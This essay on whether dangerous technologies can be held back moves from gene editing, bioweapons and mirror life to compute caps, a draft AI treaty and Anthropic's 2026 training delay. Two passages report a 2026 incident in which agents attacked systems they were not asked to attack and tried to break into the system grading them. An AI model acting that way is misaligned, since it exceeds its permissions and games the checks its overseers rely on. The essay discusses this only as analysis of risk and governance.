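A heritable edit is a change to the DNA of an egg, a sperm or an early embryo, which the resulting child can pass on. Governments restricted such edits long before anyone could make them reliably. By 1997, according to Cook-Deegan, every country that had explicitly addressed heritable edits had restricted them. Germany had made them a crime, Britain's licensing authority had no power to allow them, and the NIH committee would "not at present entertain" proposals for them. Countries gave up almost nothing by adopting these rules, because no safe method existed.

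By 2015, experiments on monkeys and on human embryos that could not have survived had shown that the gene-editing tool CRISPR would probably work in people. That December, the organizers of an international summit in Washington declared that it would be irresponsible to make edited children until the safety questions were settled and society broadly agreed, but they did not call for a ban. Cobb told Undark that the summit was far more open than Asilomar, with patients present and a live broadcast, but that hardly anyone asked why people wanted to do this at all. In 2017 *Science* described the advice that followed as a "yellow light".

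In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to protect them from HIV. By Cobb's account the experiment went badly wrong. The embryos had been healthy, and the editing produced mutations that differed from cell to cell, some of them new to science. A Chinese court sent He Jiankui to prison for three years, apparently for practising medicine without a licence, because it was unclear how much of what he had done was illegal. China then changed its law. *The Likely Future of Heritable Human Genome Editing* (Foong, 2025), which summarises a talk by the Stanford law professor Henry Greely, reports that He Jiankui is free and doing gene-editing research again, without state support.

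This can be seen as a failure of restraint, since the punishment came after the births, or as a success, since the condemnation was nearly universal and in the summer of 2026 journalists were still writing about gene-edited babies as something to come. But the technique was not yet good enough for a careful doctor to want to use it. As long as that is true, observers cannot tell restraint from ordinary prudence.

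Restraints on editing human embryos may soon weaken. In June 2026 scientists reported editing human embryos at the single-cell stage, using a newer technique than standard CRISPR. Tangermann (2026), in *Scientists Concerned Latest Gene Editing of Human Embryos Could "Open the Floodgates"*, covered the alarm among their colleagues. The Irish Times' *Recent advances in human embryo gene editing raise more questions* (2026) says that the newer technique may make engineered embryos possible, and describes one such method, base editing, as often superior to older ones. Stein (2026), in *Making gene-edited babies is illegal*, profiles Origin Genomics, a New York startup founded by Cathy Tie, which hopes to prove that the benefits of correcting disease genes in embryos outweigh the risks.

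In the Alliance for Regenerative Medicine's *Leading Gene and Cell Therapy Organizations Call for a 10-year Moratorium* (2025), three bodies that represent gene and cell therapy asked for a worldwide halt to heritable editing. BioNews' *International call for moratorium on genome editing of the human germline* points out that the call has no legal force and is meant as guidance for legislators. The same bodies repeated the call six months later, and ISCT's *Global Scientific Consortium Reaffirms Position on Human Heritable Genome Editing* (2025) cites commercial efforts to "normalize" the practice as the reason. These organizations have a stake in the matter, since a scandal over edited babies could damage the ordinary gene therapies that their members sell.

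The law is stronger than the call for a moratorium, but it has gaps. *Gene Therapy Organizations Call for 10-Year Ban on Heritable Genome Editing* (Flinn, 2025) describes heritable editing as banned in the United States, but Cobb told Undark that an American clinic could do it with private money. Private money can pay for laboratory work on embryos there, but it cannot lawfully pay for a pregnancy with an edited embryo, because Congress forbids the Food and Drug Administration to consider applications for one. This prohibition is a spending-bill clause that Congress first passed in 2015 and has to keep renewing.

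A national ban can also send the work abroad. In "three-person IVF", doctors combine the parents' genes with an egg from a donor so the child does not inherit the mother's faulty mitochondria (small structures in the cell that carry their own DNA). The United States prohibits it. In November 2026 the Center for Genetics and Society summarized an investigation by the news site STAT that found clinics in countries without regulation now routinely offer the procedure to foreign patients.

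Research can also escape control within a country. From the 1970s American governments mostly refused to fund research on in vitro fertilization and human embryos. Scientists using federal money largely complied, according to Cook-Deegan, but the research continued in private clinics. NIH could control recombinant DNA research because it funded that work. In 1988 Congress's technology office concluded that the government had given up its most direct means of influencing research on in vitro fertilization and embryos.

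### Biological weapons, engineered viruses and mirror life

Asilomar left out biological weapons, which were already the subject of a treaty. The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972 and came into force in March 1975, forbids states to develop, make or stockpile them. The United States had given up its offensive programme in 1969. Warmbrod and colleagues (2023), in *Biosecurity, Biosafety, and Dual Use*, credit the treaty with ending "openly offensive activities", but the Soviet Union, one of its three sponsors, secretly enlarged its programme soon after signing. The Soviet programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people, some of whom worked on making plague and anthrax resistant to antibiotics, the kind of experiment that Berg had asked scientists to put off.

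In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed bad meat. The treaty has no inspectors, so other governments could suspect the truth but not establish it. Defectors described the programme from 1989 on, and President Boris Yeltsin admitted to it in 1992, by which time the Soviet Union no longer existed to suffer any penalty. This is the clearest case of the fear behind the race argument, that one side holds back while the other quietly goes on. (The United States kept to its decision anyway, partly because it had nuclear weapons and did not think it needed germs.)

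The gain-of-function research that worries people makes a virus or bacterium more dangerous to humans than its natural relatives. After two groups made bird flu that could spread through the air between ferrets, leading influenza researchers agreed in January 2012 to stop such work for sixty days, and the halt lasted about a year. In October 2014 the American government suspended funding for such experiments on influenza, SARS and MERS viruses. The pause stopped 21 projects, though NIH later let ten of them go ahead. A new review process replaced the pause in December 2017. President Trump ordered another suspension in May 2025. The 2014 and 2025 suspensions applied to federal money, so laboratories with private or foreign funding could carry on. It has also been hard to decide what the rules should cover, because the field has no standard definition of gain of function, as Warmbrod and colleagues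 report. In 1974, by contrast, any molecular biologist could tell whether an experiment was on Berg's list.

The newest campaign is against making mirror bacteria, which do not yet exist. Many of the molecules in living things could come in either of two mirror-image forms, but life uses only one of them. A mirror bacterium would use the other. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* that such a bacterium might evade the immune defences of people, animals and plants. They asked researchers not to make one, and funders not to pay for it, unless strong evidence showed that it would be safe. Some of them had been working towards mirror cells themselves and gave up that goal.

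They thought that anyone was at least a decade from being able to build a mirror bacterium, which is much more notice than Berg had. Grace reports that Baltimore knew of nobody who had foreseen easy methods of gene splicing. Renouncing something is much easier before companies, careers and patients depend on it. But the campaign can't yet count as a case of successful restraint, because nobody has been able to make a mirror bacterium and chosen not to.

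### Whether these cases are typical

Perhaps people remember Asilomar because it was unusual. The research group AI Impacts has looked for other cases in which somebody had a strong incentive to pursue a technology but held back. Its *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* draws on three case studies by Jeffrey Heninger, which involve far more money than was at stake in 1974.

One example is geoengineering, which could reduce global warming, for example by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. It might bring benefits worth $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year and cost a thousandth as much, but climate scientists and activists have prevented even small experiments. Another is nuclear power, which Italy banned and which American safety rules made about ten times as expensive to build. The third is the human challenge trial, in which doctors deliberately infect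 volunteers to test a vaccine. Such trials might have brought covid vaccines forward by more than a month, but nobody ran one until several vaccines had been approved.

These cases are some evidence against the suspicion that restraint works only when little money is involved, but weaker evidence than the sums suggest, because it is unclear who would have received the money. Everyone would benefit from a cooler planet, but nobody in particular would be paid for it. AI Impacts calls this the biggest reason to doubt that the cases demonstrate strong resistance to temptation, and says the real temptation may have been nearer $10 billion than $1 trillion. AI developers, by contrast, expect to be paid for much of what AI does.

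The cases are also a selected sample, because AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* set out to collect examples of restraint. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists more examples that nobody on the project has investigated, from airships to the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer. Such examples can refute the claim that restraint never happens, but we can't use them to estimate how often it happens, because nobody has made a matching list of technologies that people feared and developed anyway.

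A list of restrained technologies can even mislead readers about what makes restraint work. Suppose that nine of ten restrained technologies had only a few laboratories behind them, and that the same was true of 90 of the 100 feared technologies that went ahead. Restraint then succeeded in 9 of the 99 cases with few laboratories and in 1 of the 11 cases with many, which is one in eleven both times. The number of laboratories would have made no difference, although it would look important to someone who saw only the restrained cases. These figures are invented, and the real ones are unknown.

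### Conditions under which restraint has held

Comparing the restraints that held with those that leaked gives some protection against this mistake, though with so few cases the conclusions are tentative.

| Restraint | What people gave up | Who could punish a breach | How it held |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Halt on recombinant DNA, 1974–75 | Some experiments, for about seven months | Nobody officially | No known breach |
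| NIH guidelines, from 1976 | Speed and convenience | NIH, by withholding grants | Two known breaches |
| Ban on heritable editing | A technique that was not yet reliable | Courts and regulators, within their own borders | One notorious breach |
| Biological Weapons Convention | A whole class of weapons | Nobody with powers of inspection | A vast secret programme |

Restraint has held best when it required giving up little. The biologists of 1974 lost a few months of work, and could expect the rules to loosen if the danger proved small. Most couples at risk of passing on a genetic disease can have their embryos screened, so the ban on editing embryos keeps few of them from having a healthy child. The Soviet government, by contrast, thought restraint would mean giving up a military advantage.

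When researchers have a lot to lose by holding back, restraint requires someone who can see their work and withhold something they need. NIH could withhold money, and scientists had to publish their discoveries to get credit for them, so a breach was hard to hide for long. A secret weapons programme doesn't need grants or journals. AI Impacts concludes that social norms are strongest when backed by enforceable rules, which is why even a rich company would not consider building a nuclear plant without a licence. Norms alone can disappear quickly. Climate scientists treated geoengineering as taboo for years. Then the editor of a major climate journal broke the taboo, and within two years the number of papers on geoengineering had grown more than twentyfold.

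Who decides also seems to matter. Grace reports that Berg, Watson and another organizer, Maxine Singer, all noticed scientists who believed their own experiments were safe but other people's might not be. Pollack, whose complaint started the affair, admitted that he would probably have explained away his worries if his own work had been at stake. Regulators and hospital ethics boards have the opposite bias, because they are blamed if they approve something that goes wrong and get little credit if it goes well. AI Impacts thinks this is one reason they can say no even when the benefits are worth billions.

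Finally, every restraint that lasted more than a few months was violated somewhere, and the world could withstand the violations. Cline's experiment endangered two patients, and He Jiankui's endangered a few children. Grace considers what the NIH precautions would have achieved if the danger had been real. Suppose that an engineered organism escapes from a laboratory about once a month, and that better precautions halve the rate. If the organism causes stomach aches, the precautions prevent half of them, but if a single escape would destroy civilization, they delay its destruction by about a month. Even if precautions stopped 99 escapes in 100, civilization would last only about eight years on average. AI Impacts raises the same worry about AI, arguing that two nuclear plants are roughly twice as dangerous as one, but a single powerful AI system might endanger everybody, in which case a restraint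 as strong as the one on nuclear power would not be enough.

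## Whether the pace of AI development can be controlled

Biologists mostly kept to the NIH guidelines because NIH could see their work and withhold their grants. Nobody has the same power over AI companies, which raise their own money and keep many of their methods secret. But training a frontier model (one of the most capable models at the time) takes a very large number of specialised chips. Most plans for controlling the pace of AI would rely on controlling access to those chips, much as NIH controlled access to its grants.

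### Chips and data centres

Computers train a model by repeatedly adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour. This work is usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single step of arithmetic. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Nvidia's H100, the usual reference chip, performs about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second in realistic training, so one chip would have needed more than 120 years. Developers therefore connect thousands of chips in data centres that use a lot of power.

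Few companies can make such chips, and the leading manufacturer is TSMC in Taiwan. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a treaty that uses this bottleneck. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that Yudkowsky co-founded. Under the treaty, inspectors would record each new chip at the factory and track it until its owner installed it in a declared data centre.

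Chips that companies have already sold are harder to account for. Scher and colleagues think that a site with 100,000 H100s is hard to hide and that intelligence services could probably find one with 10,000, but they are unsure about smaller sites. They calculate that 16 H100s would take 7.3 days to perform 10²² FLOP and two years to perform 10²⁴, the amount above which their proposed treaty would ban training. If larger clusters are equally efficient, doubling the number of chips halves the time.

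| H100s at the site | How easily others could find it | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100,000 | Easily | Under 3 hours |
| 10,000 | Probably easily | 28 hours |
| 1,000 | Unclear | 12 days |
| 100 | Perhaps with great difficulty | 4 months |
| 16 | With great difficulty | 2 years |

Satellites and power readings might miss a site with 1,000 chips, which could still break the ban in less than two weeks. A government would have to find these smaller clusters in its own country by requiring owners to report them, checking distributors' sales records and interviewing technicians who build data centres. These methods can work well when the government wants to find the chips. If the government is hiding them, other countries have to depend on spies, whistleblowers and short-notice inspections.

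### Checking what the chips are doing

The same chips can train a new model or run an old one for customers, so inspectors also have to know what each cluster is doing. The most convenient solution would be a tamper-resistant mechanism in each chip that reports how the owner is using it. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that engineers would need two to five years to develop one that could withstand a capable government trying to cheat. That estimate was over a year old when they wrote, and they knew of no significant progress since. Until one exists, they propose giving inspectors continuous physical access to the chips, which is practical only if the chips are in a limited number of places.

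Governments have accepted intrusive inspections before. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on a treaty to cut nuclear arsenals in 1991, and inspectors made hundreds of visits in its first few years. The International Atomic Energy Agency monitors more than 700 nuclear facilities. These precedents are good evidence that rivals can tolerate each other's inspectors, but not that the inspectors would recognise a forbidden training run. Data centres also hold trade secrets and personal data, and Scher and colleagues admit that verification could leak some of this information.

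Negotiators have also exempted activities they could not monitor. The 1963 test ban treaty allowed underground nuclear tests because other countries could not reliably detect them. An AI treaty could similarly exempt small computing clusters, but only if they remain harmless.

### A draft treaty

Miotti (2023), in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, had already proposed a worldwide ban on training AI systems with more than an agreed amount of compute (chips and the processing time on them). The draft by Scher and colleagues is much more detailed. The United States and China would lead a coalition with a technical body to run it, and either country could veto that body's decisions. The rules for training depend on the number of operations:

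- Nobody may train a model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴, a developer must hand over the code, the data and an estimate of the compute in advance, and may use only approved techniques. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both agree in writing before training starts.
- Below 10²², developers need no permission.
- Nobody may use more than 10²³ FLOP to train an existing model further.

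Training DeepSeek-R1 took four times as much compute as the treaty would allow, so the treaty would stop work on new frontier models rather than slow it down. People could keep using existing models, and the technical body could make exceptions for technologies such as medical technology and self-driving cars.

Each country would have 120 days to find and declare every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. Large data centres could stay where they were and remain privately owned, but some smaller clusters would have to move into them. Countries would update their registers every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. Broken chips would stay on the register until inspectors certified their destruction. If inspectors could not track a factory's production, the factory would have to stop making AI chips.

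Countries outside the treaty would face export controls and sanctions. If those failed, members could disrupt a project using "other means at their disposal", which is broad enough to cover sabotage or force. The restrictions would last until researchers had a record of solving problems in alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend), which might take decades.

Scher and colleagues concede that their proposal would sacrifice some of AI's benefits and the American lead, and would create powers that governments could abuse. They also acknowledge that neither the American nor the Chinese government was worried enough in 2025 to agree to it, so they suggest starting with transparency and confidence-building. The channel for AI incidents that the two governments agreed to set up in September 2026 is a small step of that kind.

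Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies* puts the United Nations at the centre instead, with a General Assembly process on verification and a prominent role for the countries most exposed to biological and cyber risks. That would give smaller states more reason to see the rules as legitimate. The two-country council would probably act faster, and its members are the two countries whose consent matters most.

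The comparison with nuclear weapons also shows the limits of control by treaty. India, Pakistan and Israel acquired nuclear weapons without joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and North Korea did so after leaving it. The treaty is still a reasonable success, since many more states might have acquired nuclear weapons without it. But Scher and colleagues think that a single superintelligence could kill everyone, so by their standard an AI agreement with the same record would be a failure.

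### Better algorithms

A limit on compute also becomes less effective as researchers learn to train equally capable models with less of it. Scher and colleagues cite research that found the compute needed to reach a given level of capability fell by two-thirds each year. At that rate, 16 H100s that need two years to train a model today could train an equally capable one in about eight months after one year of progress, in 81 days after two, and in nine days after four. Inspectors would have to look for smaller and smaller clusters, and eventually for ordinary computers in people's homes.

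Progress can also come in jumps. According to the same research, the transformer, the design behind modern language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of about seven. That is nearly two years' progress at the usual rate. Inspectors might have no warning of a jump like that.

For this reason the draft treaty restricts research as well as chips. Scher and colleagues call restricting research "normally a bad idea" but think a treaty that limited only compute would fail. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to frontier research, few enough for governments to monitor through interviews, whistleblower programmes and intelligence work.

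That estimate leaves out AI systems. In September 2026 Amodei wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because of its growing ability to build the next generation of AI. If models do much of the research, tracking the people who could do it is less useful. But those models need chips too, and inspectors could in principle see what they were working on. This would require controls on the use of models as well as their training. The draft avoids controls on use because they are more invasive, but Scher and colleagues say they become necessary once AI can substantially automate its own development. They thought their treaty would be sufficient if governments adopted it in 2025, so a treaty signed now would probably have to be stricter.

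### Open models and the Chinese lag

Once a developer publishes a model's weights (the parameters that training produced), anyone can download the model and nobody can recall it. According to Scher and colleagues, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025, and had released the weights of many of them. The draft treaty would bar people from training these models much further, but not from using them.

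Chinese developers are also close behind American ones. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's estimate that American models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead. So whenever a Chinese company publishes the weights of a leading model, anyone can download a model roughly as good as what American companies had a year before. If American companies slowed down, the gap would narrow, unless Chinese developers also slowed down because they learn from American work.

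China has stayed close to the United States in AI despite US restrictions on its access to advanced chips, so controlling chips does not guarantee control of the pace. Good algorithms may explain part of this, as may chips that Chinese developers smuggle in or rent abroad. Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, reports that Amodei asked Washington to crack down on both the smuggling and the renting. Limits on chips may matter more from now on, because a developer that wants thousands of AI systems to do its research needs enough chips to run them all at once. In any case, a treaty depends on each side being able to see the other's chips, whether or not China is short of them.

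### What companies did in 2026

In June 2026, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compared frontier models to aircraft. It called for mandatory testing by outsiders and government power to block dangerous releases, but did not ask anyone to slow down. By September, Amodei was asking for a slowdown, partly because a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems they had not been asked to attack.

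The first step of his three-step plan, putting evaluators inside each company, is meant to provide a way to check compliance with the later agreements among companies and between governments. The evaluators would look at training in progress as well as finished models, and he compared them to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. Altman promised the same day that OpenAI would admit evaluators too, and Anthropic has since begun working with them.

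On November 30 Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. StanislavKrym reproduces his explanation that the company wanted time to protect the model's weights from theft and improve its alignment. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, adds that Anthropic had paused model launches and would experiment with waiting 14 days after training a model that "advances the frontier" before using it for research on making later models more capable.

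At a Council on Foreign Relations event, Amodei said that Anthropic delayed releasing the first version of its model Claude by roughly six months because it was unsure how safe the model was. That earlier delay held back a finished model, whereas the delay of November 2026 affects how soon the next model will exist.

### How much time the delays gain

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) reports that the six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, according to a model by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher.

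The difference arises mainly because Anthropic postponed one training run but continued its research. Its staff can keep improving methods and running smaller experiments, then use what they learn when the run starts. Amodei is also talking about competition between companies. Six weeks is a long time for a company that might lose customers to a rival, even if the world gets dangerous AI on almost the same date. And if Anthropic uses the six weeks to make its weights harder to steal, the delay is worth more than the two or three days alone.

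The waiting period applies to each new model, so the delays add up. Amodei suggests that the law require a waiting period of 60 to 90 days at first and allow an agency to lengthen it. Lifland estimates the delay to two milestones: an AI that matches the best human AI researchers and so fully automates AI research, and an AI that can automate nearly all white-collar work.

| Waiting period | Delay to automated AI research | Delay to automated white-collar work |
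| --- | --- | --- |
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

In both cases the first milestone slips by roughly one waiting period and the second by nearly two. This is roughly what one would expect, because with a 14-day wait, a company always does its research with a model at least two weeks older than its newest, so its research runs about two weeks late. Late research delays the next models, and the lost time accumulates. A wait also limits how fast AI systems can build their own successors. If each new model has to wait 90 days before it can help make the next, there can be at most about four generations a year, however quickly the models work.

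The table gives medians from wide distributions, and the assumptions are generous. The group assumed that the longer wait would begin in January 2027 and apply to every small improvement, but Amodei's proposal covers only models with "significantly greater capabilities". A company could make many small improvements and argue that none was significant. The group also assumed that the 14-day wait would stay in force throughout the period of rapid progress, but Anthropic has adopted it only as an experiment.

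Lifland welcomes the waiting period but wants a longer one. The AI Futures Project also prefers to cap the compute that companies spend on AI research, and doubts Amodei's idea of blocking models that reach certain capabilities without adequate safeguards. Evaluators can count chips more easily than they can agree on how capable or safe a model is. To enforce a cap on research compute, however, they would still have to distinguish research from other work, and companies would have reason to blur that distinction.

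### Holding rivals to a slowdown

Anthropic, a frontier company, has delayed its own most important work, which refutes the claim that companies in a race cannot slow down at all. But Anthropic chose when to delay and for how long, and nobody could have punished it for carrying on. The company has also said that a pause by one laboratory would change who leads without creating the wider deliberation that is missing.

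Placing outside evaluators inside the companies would help with part of this problem, since a rival could believe a promise that the evaluators had checked. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, doubts that this is enough, and notes that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when its chief executive called for restraint. In a newsletter about the article, Karpf adds that bank regulators have an effect only because the government can impose serious penalties. This seems right about a voluntary arrangement, since an evaluator can report a broken promise but somebody else has to act on the report.

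Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, partly answers the objection by calling for a law that would require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators at every frontier company. The law would also let the government stop a company from training a model, using it internally or releasing it. Congress has not passed such a law. Amodei also mentions the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which advocated steps like Anthropic's embedded evaluators across the industry, but advocating these steps does not give anyone the power to slow a company down.

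Binding agreements between companies may also face legal obstacles. In his September essay, Amodei conceded that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support. The likely obstacle is competition law, which restricts agreements among rivals to hold back their products.

A company that decides alone to delay its model makes no agreement with its competitors. But if several companies promise each other to delay, customers can complain that they are conspiring to sell a worse product than competition would have produced. Such a promise would make it sensible for each company to slow down, but it also invites a lawsuit. The complaint would have some basis. *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger* (Allyn, 2026) reports critics' fear that a slowdown would strengthen the largest companies just as others were trying to catch up.

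A law that required every company to wait 60 days would avoid most of the problems with competition law that a private agreement would raise, because the companies would be obeying the government rather than making a deal. But neither an American law nor an agreement among American companies would slow down companies in China.

### Whether to pause first

Amodei wrote on November 30 that pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable". He gave three reasons: authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first, its benefits are great, and he believes people can build it safely. He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* (Betz, 2026) reports that a week later he said he would support a verifiable global pause that included China.

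The AI Futures Project thinks the United States should pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and show China it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. Lifland suggests two deals as models, one of which is the treaty by Scher and colleagues. If the talks failed and China's government seemed determined to race, American developers would resume work, going as slowly as they could without losing, while the United States tried to slow China down by other means.

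Amodei and Lifland disagree largely about how much time safety requires. In September Amodei thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead over China, and so probably needs an international agreement. He reads Amodei as implying that a slowdown in the United States might be enough, though Amodei does not say so outright.

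That is doubtful, because Amodei himself estimates that the American lead is rarely more than 6 to 12 months. If American companies slowed down by a year and Chinese companies did not, even a 12-month lead would be gone. A second year's delay would put China well ahead. So even his modest goal requires China to slow down, either by agreement or because it lacks chips.

Amodei is trying both to preserve America's lead in AI and to reach an agreement with China. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, lists three bills on chip controls that Amodei supports, and agrees with him that the lead is large enough to allow reasonable precautions. Tighter controls might lengthen the lead, but they also make an agreement harder to reach, since China's commerce ministry took Amodei's September proposals as proof that America wanted "technological hegemony". The draft treaty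 would instead normally allow chip sales between members, with inspectors tracking each chip, and apply export controls only to countries outside the treaty. This would give China a reason to join.

AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that starting with domestic rules may be good, although the group's earlier plan put an international agreement first. Domestic rules would let American officials practise the necessary inspections on companies they already have power over, without waiting for an agreement with China.

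By pausing first, the United States would risk a limited loss. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if it stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. American negotiators would have roughly that long to find out whether China was willing to stop, and the United States could resume if it was not. It would lose part of its lead, and perhaps all of it if the talks dragged on. Even after a quick agreement, neither government could be confident for about four months that the other had stopped, because the draft treaty allows 120 days just to find and declare the chips.

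## The claim that the benefits outweigh the risks

Suppose that governments and companies are able to slow AI development down. They still need a reason to do it, and people who raise the benefits objection think that the reasons against it are stronger. They may mean any of three things, which are easy to run together:

- Anyone who mentions the risks is denying the benefits.
- The expected gains from AI are larger than the expected losses.
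- Delay costs lives that AI would have saved.

These claims are independent. Someone who thinks AI's risks outweigh its benefits can still accept that some patients would die because of a delay.

### Who makes each claim

Etzioni and Zuckerberg accused people who warn about AI of denying its benefits. Etzioni complained only that gloomy predictions "often fail to consider" them, but Zuckerberg equated arguing against AI with arguing against safer cars, although someone can want safer cars and still worry about other effects of AI. Russell treats both remarks as accusations of Luddism, because Etzioni had also compared Musk and Stephen Hawking to the weavers who attacked mechanical looms. The charge was still around in September 2026, when Amodei complained that talking about risk gets his company accused of "doomerism".

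Manuela Veloso, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, said in June 2015 that most technologies carry risks but that the benefits outweigh them. She was speaking on a panel at the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank (McQuinn, 2015, *Will Super Intelligent Computers Become an Existential Threat to Humanity?*). Her claim is probably true of most technologies, but it is weak evidence about any particular one. Most medicines do more good than harm, and regulators still test each new drug. Veloso also asked for research money to build protections into future AI, so she was not dismissing the danger. Amodei's view in 2026 is similar. He believes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years and that not building it would deprive humanity of those cures, but he calls building it too fast "reckless".

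Marc Andreessen, a co-founder of Netscape whose investment firm backs AI companies, is the best-known person to say that delaying AI leads to deaths. In *Why AI Will Save the World*, Andreessen (2023) calls the development and spread of AI "a moral obligation". He argues that human intelligence has improved nearly everything people care about, and that AI can add to it. He expects new medicines, much cheaper goods and fewer deaths in war, because commanders with AI advisers would make fewer mistakes. Four months later, in "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto", he wrote that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives" and that preventing the AI that could have stopped those deaths is "a form of murder" (quoted in TechRadar). He discussed the manifesto with his business partner in Horowitz and Andreessen (2023), a recording their firm reposted on January 1, 2026.

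Amodei describes the harm of delay more personally, though he still wants to slow AI development. His father died of a disease for which doctors found a cure only a few years later.

Andreessen can speak of murder because he sees so little danger in developing AI quickly. He calls the idea that AI will decide to kill everyone a "category error" because, he says, software is not alive and has no goals. Russell's argument about the off switch, however, applies to any machine that is good at planning, whether or not it is alive. Andreessen accepts that criminals and hostile governments will misuse AI, but he thinks existing laws and defensive uses of AI can deal with them.

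Fortune (2023) replied to Andreessen's manifesto by asking about the lives that AI could end. I think this is the right reply, because if slowing AI down makes people responsible for the resulting deaths, so does speeding it up. Andreessen needs to compare the two death tolls, but he considers only the deaths from going slowly. Fortune also asked whether anyone was seriously calling for a slowdown of AI in science and medicine. That question was harder to dismiss by 2026, since Amodei wanted to slow down the same frontier models that he expects to cure diseases.

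### Russell's two replies

Russell replies to Etzioni and Zuckerberg by asking whether nuclear safety engineers are "against electricity". He then argues that the objection is backwards for two reasons. If AI had no potential benefits, nobody would have a motive to build it, so there would be no danger of anyone reaching human-level AI. And if people fail to deal with the risks, there will be no benefits.

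Warnings about advanced AI do not deny its benefits. People who give these warnings assume that companies will keep building more capable systems, and companies do this because they expect the systems to be useful. The expected benefits are therefore part of the reason for the worry. Amodei is a clear counterexample to Zuckerberg's claim, because he makes some of the largest claims for AI in medicine and has been among the most public in asking for a slowdown.

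But the point about motive doesn't weaken Veloso's claim. People build both casinos and vaccine factories because they expect to gain, so we can't tell from their motive whether the gains are larger than the harm.

Russell's other point, about failing to deal with the risks, is too strong an answer to Veloso if taken literally. If AI has a 2 percent chance of ending in disaster and nobody does anything about it, there is still a 98 percent chance of getting the benefits. People might also enjoy years of better medicine before the disaster came. Russell's conclusion follows only if disaster is nearly certain without further work. He believes something like this about superhuman machines that pursue a fixed objective, but anyone who puts the risk at 2 percent rejects that premise, so his reply cannot settle the disagreement.

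Russell also does not answer Andreessen, because a patient who will die this year gains nothing from a cure that arrives safely in ten years. But Russell does establish that a disaster would deprive people of the benefits of AI as well as whatever else it destroyed, and this matters when estimating what a precaution is worth.

Whether the benefits outweigh the risks also depends on which AI systems the benefits come from. A car that brakes for pedestrians, or a program that reads X-rays, does not have to be smarter than people at everything. If Zuckerberg's examples were the only benefits, people could have most of them without building the systems that Russell fears. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would allow exceptions for medical technology and self-driving cars for a similar reason. This reply is much weaker against Amodei's hopes, because curing most diseases in a decade probably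 requires very capable AI.

### Pinker's appeal to a culture of safety

Veloso's claim is easier to defend if the risks will shrink without anyone warning about them. Pinker's *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas* (2019) gives a reason to expect this. Pinker points out that death rates from industrial, domestic and transport accidents have fallen by more than 95 percent since their peaks in the first half of the twentieth century. Governments and engineers achieved this by studying accident statistics and responding with regulations, safety devices and new designs. He expects AI to become safer in the same way, as developers build it in small steps, test it and adjust it.

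Russell answers that a culture of safety consists of people who point out possible failures and find ways to prevent them. Citing that culture as a reason for those people to stop is odd. He adds that the same advanced societies produced Chernobyl, Fukushima and global warming.

I think Russell is right about what a safety culture is, but the method Pinker describes has a bigger problem. Engineers have accident statistics because accidents are frequent and each one kills only a few people. Carmakers can learn from ten thousand crashes, but nobody would be left to learn from an accident that killed everyone. Irving (2026), in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions Until It's Too Late*, puts the chance that everyone dies because of smarter-than-human AI at about 50 percent. Even if the chance is much lower, feedback from accidents is a poor defence against one that could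 kill everyone.

Pinker's argument is stronger if small AI accidents come before large ones, and there is some evidence that they do. When OpenAI's agents attacked outside computer systems in 2026, nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal. Amodei gives the incident as one of his two reasons for slowing down, so people did learn from a mistake that did little harm, much as Pinker would predict. But Amodei learned from it by imagining what a more capable swarm with similar faults could do, which is the sort of reasoning Pinker criticised. Pinker also reassured readers in 2019 that no AI program had made a move towards taking over the laboratory, whereas the agents in 2026 tried to break into the system that was grading them.

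In the same essay, Pinker considers a computer that is malevolent, all-powerful and tamperproof, and advises, "Don't build one." This is sensible advice, but it depends on people being able to decide not to build something. Anyone who claims that research cannot be controlled therefore cannot also rely on it.

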